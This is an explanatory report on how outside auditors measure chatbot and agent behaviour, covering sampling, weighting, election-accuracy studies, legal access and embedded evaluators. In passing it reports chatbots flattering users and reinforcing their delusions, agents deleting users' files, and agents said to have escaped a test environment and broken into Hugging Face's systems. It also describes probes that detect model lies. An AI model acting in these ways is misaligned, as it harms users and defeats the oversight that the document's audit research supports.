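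Even if agents misbehave no more often per use, a rise in use means more incidents and more harm. To find out whether the agents themselves are getting worse, an auditor needs to know how much people use them. AI companies have these figures for their own products. An outside auditor could count the ordinary screenshots of agents at work that users post on X, and check whether reports of disobedience are growing faster than those screenshots. This would roughly adjust for changes in how much people use agents and how much they post about them, but not for users becoming more likely to post failures in particular.

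### Worse models or pickier judges?

Users' complaints are also published evidence, and people have complained that almost every popular chatbot was getting worse. Sometimes the model had changed, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but people may also come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the second explanation with the public records of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names.

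The researchers kept 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of supposedly frozen models, which were either dated versions that companies offered as fixed or models with published weights. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

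A decline in one model changes which model wins users' votes, while a higher standard among voters changes how often they reject both. Suppose two models' answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10, and a voter who accepts anything of at least 5 picks the better one. If her standard rises to 8, she rejects both, although neither model has changed. If her standard stays at 5 but the better model declines from 7 to 5.5, she votes for the other one. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, give or take about 2 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

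This comparison would not reveal two models getting worse together, or users asking harder questions. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend, to 1.63 points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time, and those who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who first voted in 2023. Voters were identified by internet address, which several people may share.

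It was harder to rule out that companies had changed the hidden instructions or settings of the frozen models. The records contain no text, but they give the length of every answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore checked whether each model's answers grew longer or shorter over time, after adjusting for the opponent and the prompt's length and language. Only eight models passed their strict test of stability.

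A model could fail this test even if its provider changed nothing. Users may have begun asking questions that need longer answers, and a strict rule can exclude models with only slight trends. Among pairs of the eight stable models, "both are bad" still rose by 1.16 points a month. Changes in how companies ran the other models might explain part of the gap between 1.16 and 1.71, but those pairs also covered different models and dates. Stable length also doesn't prove that answer quality stayed the same.

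These votes end in August 2024, but the problem affects any audit that uses human ratings in several waves. As with a new AI scorer, an auditor can check for it by having the raters re-mark saved answers from the first wave. Chen, Zheng and Zhu made a similar correction. They estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

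### What weighting can repair

If a sample has too many people or conversations of one kind, the auditor can give them less weight. For each group she multiplies the rate in her sample by the group's true share of all use, then adds up the results:

weighted rate = sum of (group's true share × rate in the group's sample).

She can sometimes get the true shares from the company. By mid-2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research with OpenAI. Suppose 60% of an auditor's 1,000 donated chats are about work, and she finds bad advice in 1% of the work chats and 4% of the others. Her unweighted rate is 2.2%. With the true shares at 30% and 70%, it becomes

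0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because the 400 other chats now determine most of it. In this example, the 1,000 chats give about as much information as 727 chats from a sample that needed no weighting. The true shares must also come from the same period as the sample. About 80% of ChatGPT's early users had typically masculine names, but that gap has since closed, so weighting a new sample by the old shares would distort the result.

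Weighting can't represent a group that is missing from the sample. No weight applied to Grok's public images will show what people made privately in its app. Weighting also doesn't help when the output itself affects whether someone shares it. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are bizarre, and users share one in 100 of those but only one in 1,000 ordinary answers. About 9% of shared answers will then be bizarre. If these rates are the same for all ages and both sexes, adjusting for age and sex leaves the figure at 9%. A larger sample only makes the wrong figure more precise. To correct it, the auditor would need to know how much more likely people are to share bizarre answers, perhaps by asking a panel of users for all their conversations and checking which ones they had shared.

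### The people in the records

A person who posts a screenshot has agreed to let others see it, but probably wasn't thinking of researchers. Someone who shares a ChatGPT link with a friend may not expect a journalist to read it years later. A data donor can explicitly consent, but only for herself, and her chat history may include a friend's messages or a colleague's medical problem.

Many of the people in Grok's images had even less choice. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. A collection of the resulting images therefore includes altered pictures of people who never used Grok, and a researcher who publishes examples may spread the harm further. Bouchaud also used software to guess users' gender from their profile pictures and first names. Only 30% of the pictures showed a face, and the software classified 83% of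 those as male. Such guesses may help describe a group, but they create new personal information about people who never agreed to it.

Researchers can reduce these risks by removing details they don't need. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's team deleted usernames and account numbers before reviewing posts, and used only language models that don't retain what they receive. The study with OpenAI reported only combined results for groups of at least 100 users. Chatbot Arena's records contain no prompts or answers, and have a code in place of each voter's internet address. However, deleting a username does not make a quoted post anonymous, because anyone can search for its wording.

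These protections also make findings harder to check. Bouchaud documented the images of children but did not publish them, so other researchers cannot judge from the report whether the labels were right.

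## How much of a system's behaviour does a sample cover?

An auditor who writes her own questions doesn't depend on what users choose to share, but her choice of questions determines which uses her results describe. Before collecting data, she should define the target population, the full set of uses she wants to make a claim about. For example, "ChatGPT misinforms voters" could refer to free or paying users, voters in Ohio or Texas, conversations in English or Spanish, first questions or tenth follow-ups, and answers with or without web search.

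In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested six models' answers to American voters and described the limits of their sample unusually fully:

| Dimension | What the sample covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nobody in particular | People with saved profiles and earlier chats |
| Questions | 15 ordinary and 5 leading questions per state | Users' own wording and added context |
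| Languages | English and Spanish | All others |
| Places | Ten states | The other 40 |
| Product | Free default models, five of the six through an API | Those five companies' apps, and paid versions |
| Length | One question, asked once | Follow-ups and long conversations |
| Tools | Web search switched on | Answers without a search |

The researchers chose the ten states partly because those states had recent changes in the law, lawsuits or disputes over how they run elections. Outdated answers were most likely there, so the researchers warn against treating the results as national averages.

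### An average or a worst case?

An audit can estimate how often something happens or search for the worst that can happen. An estimate requires a sample that resembles real use or is weighted to match it. In this study, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The simple average is 63%, but if a tenth of real questions were in Spanish, the weighted average would be 69%. An auditor needs the weighted figure to estimate how many voters are likely to get a bad answer.

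An auditor searching for the worst case chooses difficult inputs and keeps trying. One authentic failure is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot never does something. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NPR's journalists got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for when they pushed. This result doesn't show how many voters receive such a list. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, because a different approach might have found one.

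An auditor can also define a difficult category in advance and estimate the failure rate within it. The leading questions in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues formed such a category, since each contained a false or misleading claim about elections. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. That rate is for single leading questions, and it may not hold when a user who believes the claim keeps arguing.

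### The API and the app

Most auditors test language models through an API, although most people use them through an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how much this difference matters in long conversations with users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They wrote 14 opening messages, including one from a user who has slept for two hours and thinks the lifts in the building are responding to their thoughts. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and easily led user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand, for a total of 56 conversations.

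Two assistants marked every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several.

| Model and route | Harmful score per reply | Helpful score per reply |
|---|---|---|
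| GPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, app | 2.3 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o's harmful scores differ by 5.3 points between the API and the app, with a standard error of about 2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5's differences are in the opposite direction but small enough to be noise. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. GPT-5's harmful score was 85% lower than GPT-4o's through the API, but 69% lower in the app.

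OpenAI said the GPT-5 endpoint pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT, but the app may still have had different hidden instructions, tools and filters. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did the same. Such routing would make GPT-4o look more like GPT-5 in the app, which is consistent with the scores, but the researchers could not observe it.

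The results also depended on the length of the conversation, and a five-turn test would have missed most of the difference between the two models. In the app, they escalated and reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often as the conversation went on.

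The researchers compared their API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of the same 14 openings. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but in October it showed more helpful behaviour. Because GPT-4o was stable, a change in the test is a less likely cause of this difference. Both GPT-5 runs used the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest", OpenAI's name for whichever version is current, so some change was to be expected. But anyone who relied on the August result in October would have been badly misled.

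The study also covers a narrow population, since it used only paid accounts, temporary chats and one kind of simulated user. The two assistants agreed only moderately when they marked individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41.

### When is a copy a fair stand-in?

A copied chatbot, such as Harvey's version of Amazon's Rufus or AI Watchman's approximation of ChatGPT, is most useful when it makes the same mistakes as the real product on the same questions, not just the same number of mistakes.

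Suppose an auditor asks a copy 5,000 questions and gets 4% wrong answers. She then asks both the copy and the app another 200 questions. The copy gets 10 wrong and the app 14, so she adds the difference of 2 percentage points to the 4% and estimates that the app is wrong 6% of the time. If the copy's ten errors are all among the app's 14, her estimate has a standard error of about 1 point. With only the 200 app answers, the standard error would have been 1.8 points, and she would have had to ask the app about 400 more questions to match that precision. But if only four of the errors coincide, the standard error is 2 points, and the app answers alone would have given a more precise estimate. She also has to repeat the comparison in every wave, because the company can change the app without changing the API.

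An auditor testing a claim about models rather than a product doesn't need a faithful copy of the product. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using their own instructions. Among the replies they analysed from models that had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same posts. The list of techniques was broad and included ordinary appeals to logic. The mix of techniques depended on the subject, with encouragement appearing in 53% of replies about mental health but 20% overall. The simulated user's manner made little difference. The posts came in equal numbers from four forums, so the overall figures don't estimate what the users of any real chatbot see.

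### Users with a history

Vasilyev and Kirgis's team both used temporary chats, which exclude everything a chatbot does with its memory of a user. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A trend over several conversations reveals more about the risk than a single remark, but a test limited to one session can't show how a chatbot responds to that trend. Mitchell and colleagues also want researchers to measure how users' well-being, beliefs and dependence change over time, which an auditor can't learn from outputs alone.

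An auditor can build up histories on test accounts, as in a sock-puppet audit. The number of different histories then limits what she can claim about users in general. If she asks the system a thousand questions from one account, she learns a great deal about how it treats one user but little about how it treats users with other histories.

She also has to test the accounts she is comparing at the same time. States United's *AI and Elections*, a non-profit's study of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, compared a signed-out browser with a Google account that had a history of visiting election-sceptical sites. Around 2 February 2026, Google began answering many election questions with bare lists of links instead of written summaries. All 79 answers from the sceptic's account date from then or later and contain only links. These links were broadly similar to those in the signed-out browser, but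 without summaries the researchers could not compare tone or emphasis. They had collected signed-out summaries from 28 to 30 January, so testing the sceptic's account on those days too would have given them at least some text to compare.

### Actions an outsider can't see

A chatbot's answer is its main output, but an AI agent's answer may only report what it did elsewhere. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest printer ink, and it replies that it has placed the order. An auditor can check the price and the user's card statement, but can't see which personal details the agent sent to other sellers, because those records are on servers run by the sellers and the agent company.

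An auditor can see more of what an agent does if she controls the systems it acts on. For example, she can give it a mailbox and a folder of files, set up a test shop that logs every request, and compare all three before and after the task. This covers only what the agent does on her systems with the permissions she gave it. An agent in a company's payroll system has other permissions and can make other mistakes, and people outside the company may never hear of them. Public reports of agents deleting files exist only because users noticed the loss and posted about it.

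### What zero failures can show

States United found no factual errors in 402 answers in early 2026. A clean result like this puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent queries all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 402 answers, the limit is 0.7%. However, at least 79 of them were only links, with no sentences that could be wrong, and leaving those out raises the limit to 0.9%. The answers were also not independent, because the researchers asked the same 30 or so questions repeatedly. If a system always answered the same question the same way, the 402 answers would be no more informative than 30, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

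An auditor who collects 3,000 independent answers and finds no failures still can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Suppose all her questions were about medicines. ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University. If one message in 1,000 concerned medicines, that failure rate would mean 2,500 bad answers about medicines every day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, she would need three million answers with no failures. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers, or one in 630.

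Long conversations are expensive to test, so samples are small and the upper limits are much looser. Kirgis's team ran 14 for each combination of model and route, and if all 14 were clean, the upper limit would be 19%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one user in 10,000 had a seriously harmful conversation each week, that would be 80,000 people. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 conversations, an auditor would need about 30,000 clean ones.

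An auditor can learn more by concentrating on the uses where she expects failures. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a user in crisis, and she finds no failures in a representative sample of 3,000 of them. Failures in crisis conversations then affect at most about one conversation in 100,000 overall. But these results don't measure failures in the other 99%.

### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

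Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and the error rates they found differed widely. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covered 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In the *Washington Post*'s *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides for addresses in every US county.

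| Study | Date | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Google AI and ChatGPT | Registration and election dates, six states | 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) of answers contained a factual error |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Google AI and ChatGPT | A wider set, mostly about three states | No factual errors in 402 answers |
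| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots | News topics, including elections | Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, five through an API | Voting rules in ten higher-risk states | 29% of English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Seven platforms | Popular searches about voting and candidates | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong |
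| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Six chatbots | Voter guides for particular addresses | 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one |

The studies asked different questions and counted different things, so they don't show that errors disappeared in winter, surged by June and fell by half in October, as their results in date order seem to suggest. States United changed its questions and its states between rounds, so the improvement it found may not come entirely from the chatbots. It also counted only false statements as errors. In the round where it found no errors, ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time. De la Fuente's team included serious omissions in its 29% figure. Without them, the figure is 12%, which includes two answers from Meta's model that put election day on 4 November.

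Other groups also got very different rates from a single set of answers. Forum AI's 36% rises to 90% if bias and poor choice of sources count as failures. In the October study of close races, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline. Across all the study's questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

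The *Post*'s results are easy to misread because they use two denominators. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) called the 48% an error rate, but those guides named no district. Of all the guides, about 11% named the wrong district and 41% the right one. ChatGPT was among the chatbots least often wrong, mainly because it usually named no district. Sampling by county also gives a small rural county the same weight as Los Angeles County. Big urban counties contain parts of several districts, which makes the right one harder to identify, so the error rate for a typical voter may be higher. OpenAI and Amazon apparently changed how their chatbots handled such requests after the *Post* contacted them, so the results for those two were soon out of date.

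The mix of chatbots also affects an average. On voting questions in the October study, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. States United cites a survey in which 44% of American adults reported using ChatGPT, far more than reported using any other chatbot. An average weighted by use would therefore probably be below 13.9%.

The two studies agree more on how the chatbots rank than on their rates. De la Fuente's team used an API and different questions but also found ChatGPT's model more accurate than Claude's, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude's. Both studies found that Spanish speakers got worse service, though in different ways. In June the Spanish answers were more often incomplete, outdated or wrong, while in October the chatbots more often gave no answer in Spanish (32% of the time,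 compared with 14% in English).

It is also unclear how many voters these rates apply to. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8% of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information, while Schaul and Duncan cite another in which two in five Americans had used AI for that purpose. People answering the second question may have counted the AI summaries in search results, which many see without opening a chatbot.

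## What access do outside auditors have in law and in practice?

An auditor can often reach parts of a system that the company's terms or the law do not permit her to test. For example, she can use a script to type questions into a chatbot's web page and save the replies, even if the company's terms forbid scripts.

Companies that sell an API expect scripts to use it, so permission is seldom a problem. Consumer apps have stricter terms. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms forbade extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's forbade using a bot or script without an API key or express permission. Auditors can comply with such rules by entering prompts by hand, as Harvey's and Kirgis's teams did, but this limits them to a few hundred prompts. Sock puppet accounts may also break rules against false personal details.

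Some data is hard to get on any terms. For example, fewer than a quarter of the endpoints Chauvin's team could reach returned word probabilities. Research programmes help a little. OpenAI has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for about 18 waves of AI Watchman's panel on GPT-4.1. But the company chooses who gets the credits, and they don't cover tests of the app.

Rate limits, which cap how many questions an account can send, helped keep Cen's team out of the consumer apps. Other auditors can't afford access. After X ended free access to its API in 2023, large-scale access cost about $42,000 a month. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China or Russia, so an auditor there who uses a foreign network address breaks the companies' terms and may get different answers.

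A company can also close an auditor's accounts. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser plug-in that recorded political adverts. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as an order from the Federal Trade Commission required. A Commission official replied that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

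### Is it a crime to break the terms?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Researchers feared that the law might cover breaking a website's terms. In 2016, Christian Sandvig, who had set out the five audit designs, challenged the law in court with several colleagues. Two of them planned to test hiring sites for discrimination with invented job seekers, which the sites' terms forbade.

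In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not criminal, so he did not have to decide whether the US Constitution protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow his reading of the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier,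 such as a password, can.

An auditor who asks a chatbot ordinary questions from her own account is fairly safe from prosecution. She is at greater risk if the company blocks her and she returns under another name. In 2022, the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites would not by itself justify federal charges. A later administration can change that policy, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

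### Contract claims and X's suit against the Center

A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a company that analysed public profiles, shows that scraping can breach a contract even when it probably doesn't violate computer-misuse law. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that collecting pages open to anyone probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and through contractors' use of false profiles. The parties settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

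A contract binds only those who accept it. In 2024, a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a data-collection company, because Meta's terms did not cover scraping public pages without logging in. The ruling helps auditors of public feeds more than auditors of chatbots, which often require an account.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research. X alleged that the Center had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts for a report on hate speech, and had used another organisation's login to access X data held by an analytics company. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost after the Center published its findings.

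A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover losses that speech had caused. He also found that X had not alleged the technological harm that the computer-misuse law requires. X appealed.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to claim huge damages for bad publicity, but does not establish that researchers may scrape. A company could still sue for the direct cost of automated requests. X tried to set that cost in advance in its November 2024 terms, under which anyone who views more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small non-profit to defend.

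### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish research that follows certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

The technical part is harder to design, because a researcher trying to extract bomb-making instructions looks much like someone who wants to build a bomb. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could set up an independent appeals process for suspended accounts.

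In the US, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected some researchers and journalists who collect public data from social platforms, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version passed. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It thought their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

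The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a working safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against those who test responsibly. But the code is voluntary and the chapter covers only the most serious risks, so it would do little for an auditor studying salary advice.

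### Europe's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections or children.

Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, and the platform must provide access without undue delay. Universities and non-profit groups both qualify, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

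A researcher who wants data that isn't public applies to a national regulator, which for many large platforms is Ireland's. Under rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, the regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

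The 2025 rules list examples of data that researchers can request, including data on recommendations and the results of platforms' tests of new features. Researchers could use the test results to tell whether a 16-year-old's feed differed from an adult's because of her age or because the platform had put her account in an experiment. The request process is too slow to catch a brief fault as it happens, but it could reveal one later if the platform kept the records. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but does not allow them to open false accounts.

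The Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the Act on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million. One of the three violations was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected to X's application process and to its terms, which forbade eligible researchers from scraping. X challenged the fine in court. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

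### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Whether the EU's Digital Services Act covers a chatbot depends on how people use it. Grok's public replies are part of X, which the European Commission has designated under the Act, so the Act covers them. Google's AI summaries appear in a search engine that the Commission has also designated. A separate chatbot is harder to classify because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and private conversations aren't spread to the public.

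A chatbot that searches the web may instead count as a search engine. The Act's definition covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results in any format. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. But the duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still assessing whether ChatGPT qualified. If it designated only the search feature, researchers might have no right to data about conversations that don't use search.

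### Is black-box access enough?

An auditor with full permission to query a system may still be unable to answer her question from its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine and modify the model, including its weights and the internal signals it produces as it runs. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the company built and runs the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

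Black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can find failures but can't show that none exist, because no auditor can try every possible input. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

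Black-box access also makes it hard to study the parts of a system, such as the model and its filters, separately. With records of recent changes to each part, Dai's team might have explained the rise in refusals it found.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With access only to outputs, she can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. With white-box access, she can use the model's internal signals to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to their politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of even-handed answers, although the classifier may fail because it isn't good enough.

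In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works whatever the model's design. Their further claim that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong for tests through an API, since GPT-4o behaved differently there than in ChatGPT. White-box access has a similar weakness, because an auditor can have a model's weights and still not know which hidden instructions or filters its users encounter.

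The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient. How much more access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to find out.

### Trading access for data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They tested many combinations of access to the model, number of queries and probe size, which stood for computing power, and recorded how well each probe did. If two combinations did equally well, an auditor could swap one for the other.

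The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Making the probe larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so they already contain the information needed to estimate it. For the same reason, testing more pairs of résumés usually helps a résumé audit more than access to the model's weights does.

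In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose an input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. A probe that received only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Accuracy rose when the probe also had access to the model's raw score, and rose further when it had access to some of the model's internal layers.

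The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, which the researchers had taken from an existing dataset. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages were roughly as follows:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
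| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts but no internal layers. Access to more layers added little. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the lack of internal access.

These probes were trained on labelled lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the scores for two of the models were close to chance. More access sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the probes had learned signs specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor with access to a model's internals therefore can't assume that her detector will work on kinds of lie that weren't in its training data.

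The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their figures may not apply to a commercial chatbot. The probes also judged queries chosen in advance, whereas a human auditor can ask follow-up questions. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators decide on access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. An auditor who is denied a model's weights could then negotiate for more free queries. These would help her measure a fairness gap but might do little to expose a faked answer.

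### Evaluators inside the company

Companies resist deeper access partly because auditors could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on company premises. They compare the second option to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

AI companies began to accept something like this in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

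On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

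On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and redact confidential information. The table compares the published terms of three arrangements with the position of an outside auditor.

| Evaluator | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publication |
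|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
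| Outside auditor | The public product or API | The company has no right to see or edit the report first |

Some of OpenAI's terms can keep particular findings from being published, though it has no general veto. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings.

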